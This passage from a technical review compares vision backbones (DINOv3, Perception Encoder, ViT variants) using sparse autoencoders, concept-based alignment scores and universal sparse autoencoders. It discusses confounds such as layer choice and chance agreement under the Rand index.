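The cleanest way to measure the effect of training is to keep the architecture fixed, as the two ConvNeXt V2-L models do. Beattie and colleagues come close to this for unsupervised concepts. They trained Matryoshka TopK SAEs on two plain transformers of size ViT-L. One was DINOv3, trained mainly on images without captions, and the other was Perception Encoder, trained to match images with text. These are their scores on ADE20K:

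| Backbone | mAP | Coverage | Purity@16 | Probe *R* | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.389 | 0.576 | 0.788 | 0.479 | 64 |
| Perception Encoder | 0.110 | 0.092 | 0.557 | 0.123 | 128 |

DINOv3's dictionary covered 87 classes, while Perception Encoder's covered 14. Beattie and colleagues suggest that training on images alone produces activations that are easier to separate into concepts.

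However, the choice of layer could explain much of the gap. The study's main text specifies the final layer for DINOv3 but doesn't specify a layer for Perception Encoder, whose own paper is subtitled "The best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network". If the SAE used Perception Encoder's final layer, it may have missed the backbone's best concepts. DINOv3's mAP is 3.5 times that of Perception Encoder, but in every size of DINOv3, moving from the middle of the network to the last layer changed mAP by more than a factor of four. A fair test would try several layers of each backbone, report the best, and correct for the difference in the number of active atoms.

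In the human tests of SAE atoms, people located and described the atoms of a label-trained ViT-B better than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3, so training on images alone does not always give clearer concepts.

When parameters are limited, these results are a reason to compare differently trained versions of one small backbone before comparing architectures. The versions need the same amount of memory and produce activations of the same shape, so the rest of the procedure can stay the same. For both ConvNeXt and ViT backbones, versions trained only to fill in hidden parts of images seem a poor first choice when the concepts must be easy to read.

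### Do different backbones share concepts?

Two backbones could score equally well and still have different concepts. Finding out requires comparing which image positions activate each concept. Comparing the directions of their atoms wouldn't work, because cosine similarity is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates have unrelated meanings.

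Concept-based alignment compares backbones by how they group image regions. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben and colleagues first find concepts in each backbone separately, as clusters of activations. They then calculate the fraction of region pairs that are either in the same cluster in both backbones or in different clusters in both. Suppose one backbone groups four patches as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another groups them as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Both groupings put 1 and 2 together and separate 4 from each of them, but they differ on the other three pairs, so the alignment is 3/6 = 0.5. The full method also allows partial membership of several clusters and can compare individual concepts.

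The four backbones were all ViT-B models with 16-pixel patches, so only their training differed. One was trained on class labels, and the others were CLIP, DINO and MAE. In every pair, the early layers were more alike than the late ones. DINO and MAE, both trained on images alone, were more like each other than like CLIP or the label-trained model. In layer 6, DINO and MAE both had concepts for blurred areas and zebra stripes, but some concepts for fine or vertical textures had no close match.

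In the second-to-last layer, CLIP, DINO and MAE kept related concepts, such as those for different dogs, closer together than the label-trained model did. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that pushing similar concepts apart may help a classifier avoid confusing them.

The alignment scores need a baseline because, with hard clusters, the measure is the Rand index, which can be high by chance. Two unrelated groupings with 100 equally large clusters each would agree on 98 per cent of pairs, because both keep most pairs apart. The scores also have a practical ceiling, since repeating the procedure on the same backbone gave an alignment of only about 0.84 in the late layers of most models. Comparing the scores of different backbone pairs is therefore more informative than looking at any single score.

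Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders in 2025 to find shared concepts during training. Each backbone has its own encoder and decoder, but all the backbones use the same list of atoms. At each training step, one backbone's encoder produces a code for an image, and every decoder reconstructs its own backbone's activation for that image from that code. An atom for "wheel" has a different direction in each backbone but the same number in the list. If the atom is active at the same positions whichever backbone supplies the code, the backbones share the concept.

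Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained ViT, and found shared concepts ranging from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. The training favours shared concepts because an atom that helps to rebuild only one backbone's activations reduces the total error less than one that helps with all three. Separately trained dictionaries would give a better idea of how much is specific to each backbone.

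Both studies compared only plain vision transformers (ViTs). They found that differently trained ViTs share some concepts, but did not test whether ResNet, ConvNeXt or Swin share them too. Either method could include these networks once the grids are matched, for example by averaging each 2 × 2 block of ViT patches to reduce a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7.

A universal SAE has as many weights to train as separate SAEs with the same number of atoms. With 6,144 atoms, the total for ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T is about 14.2 million either way. But a universal SAE could save work later, because a researcher could name the atoms once, using a large backbone on a server, and then put only a small backbone and its encoder on a device. For ViT-S, that encoder would have 2.4 million weights. Before relying on the names, the researcher would have to check that each atom responds to the same thing in both backbones.
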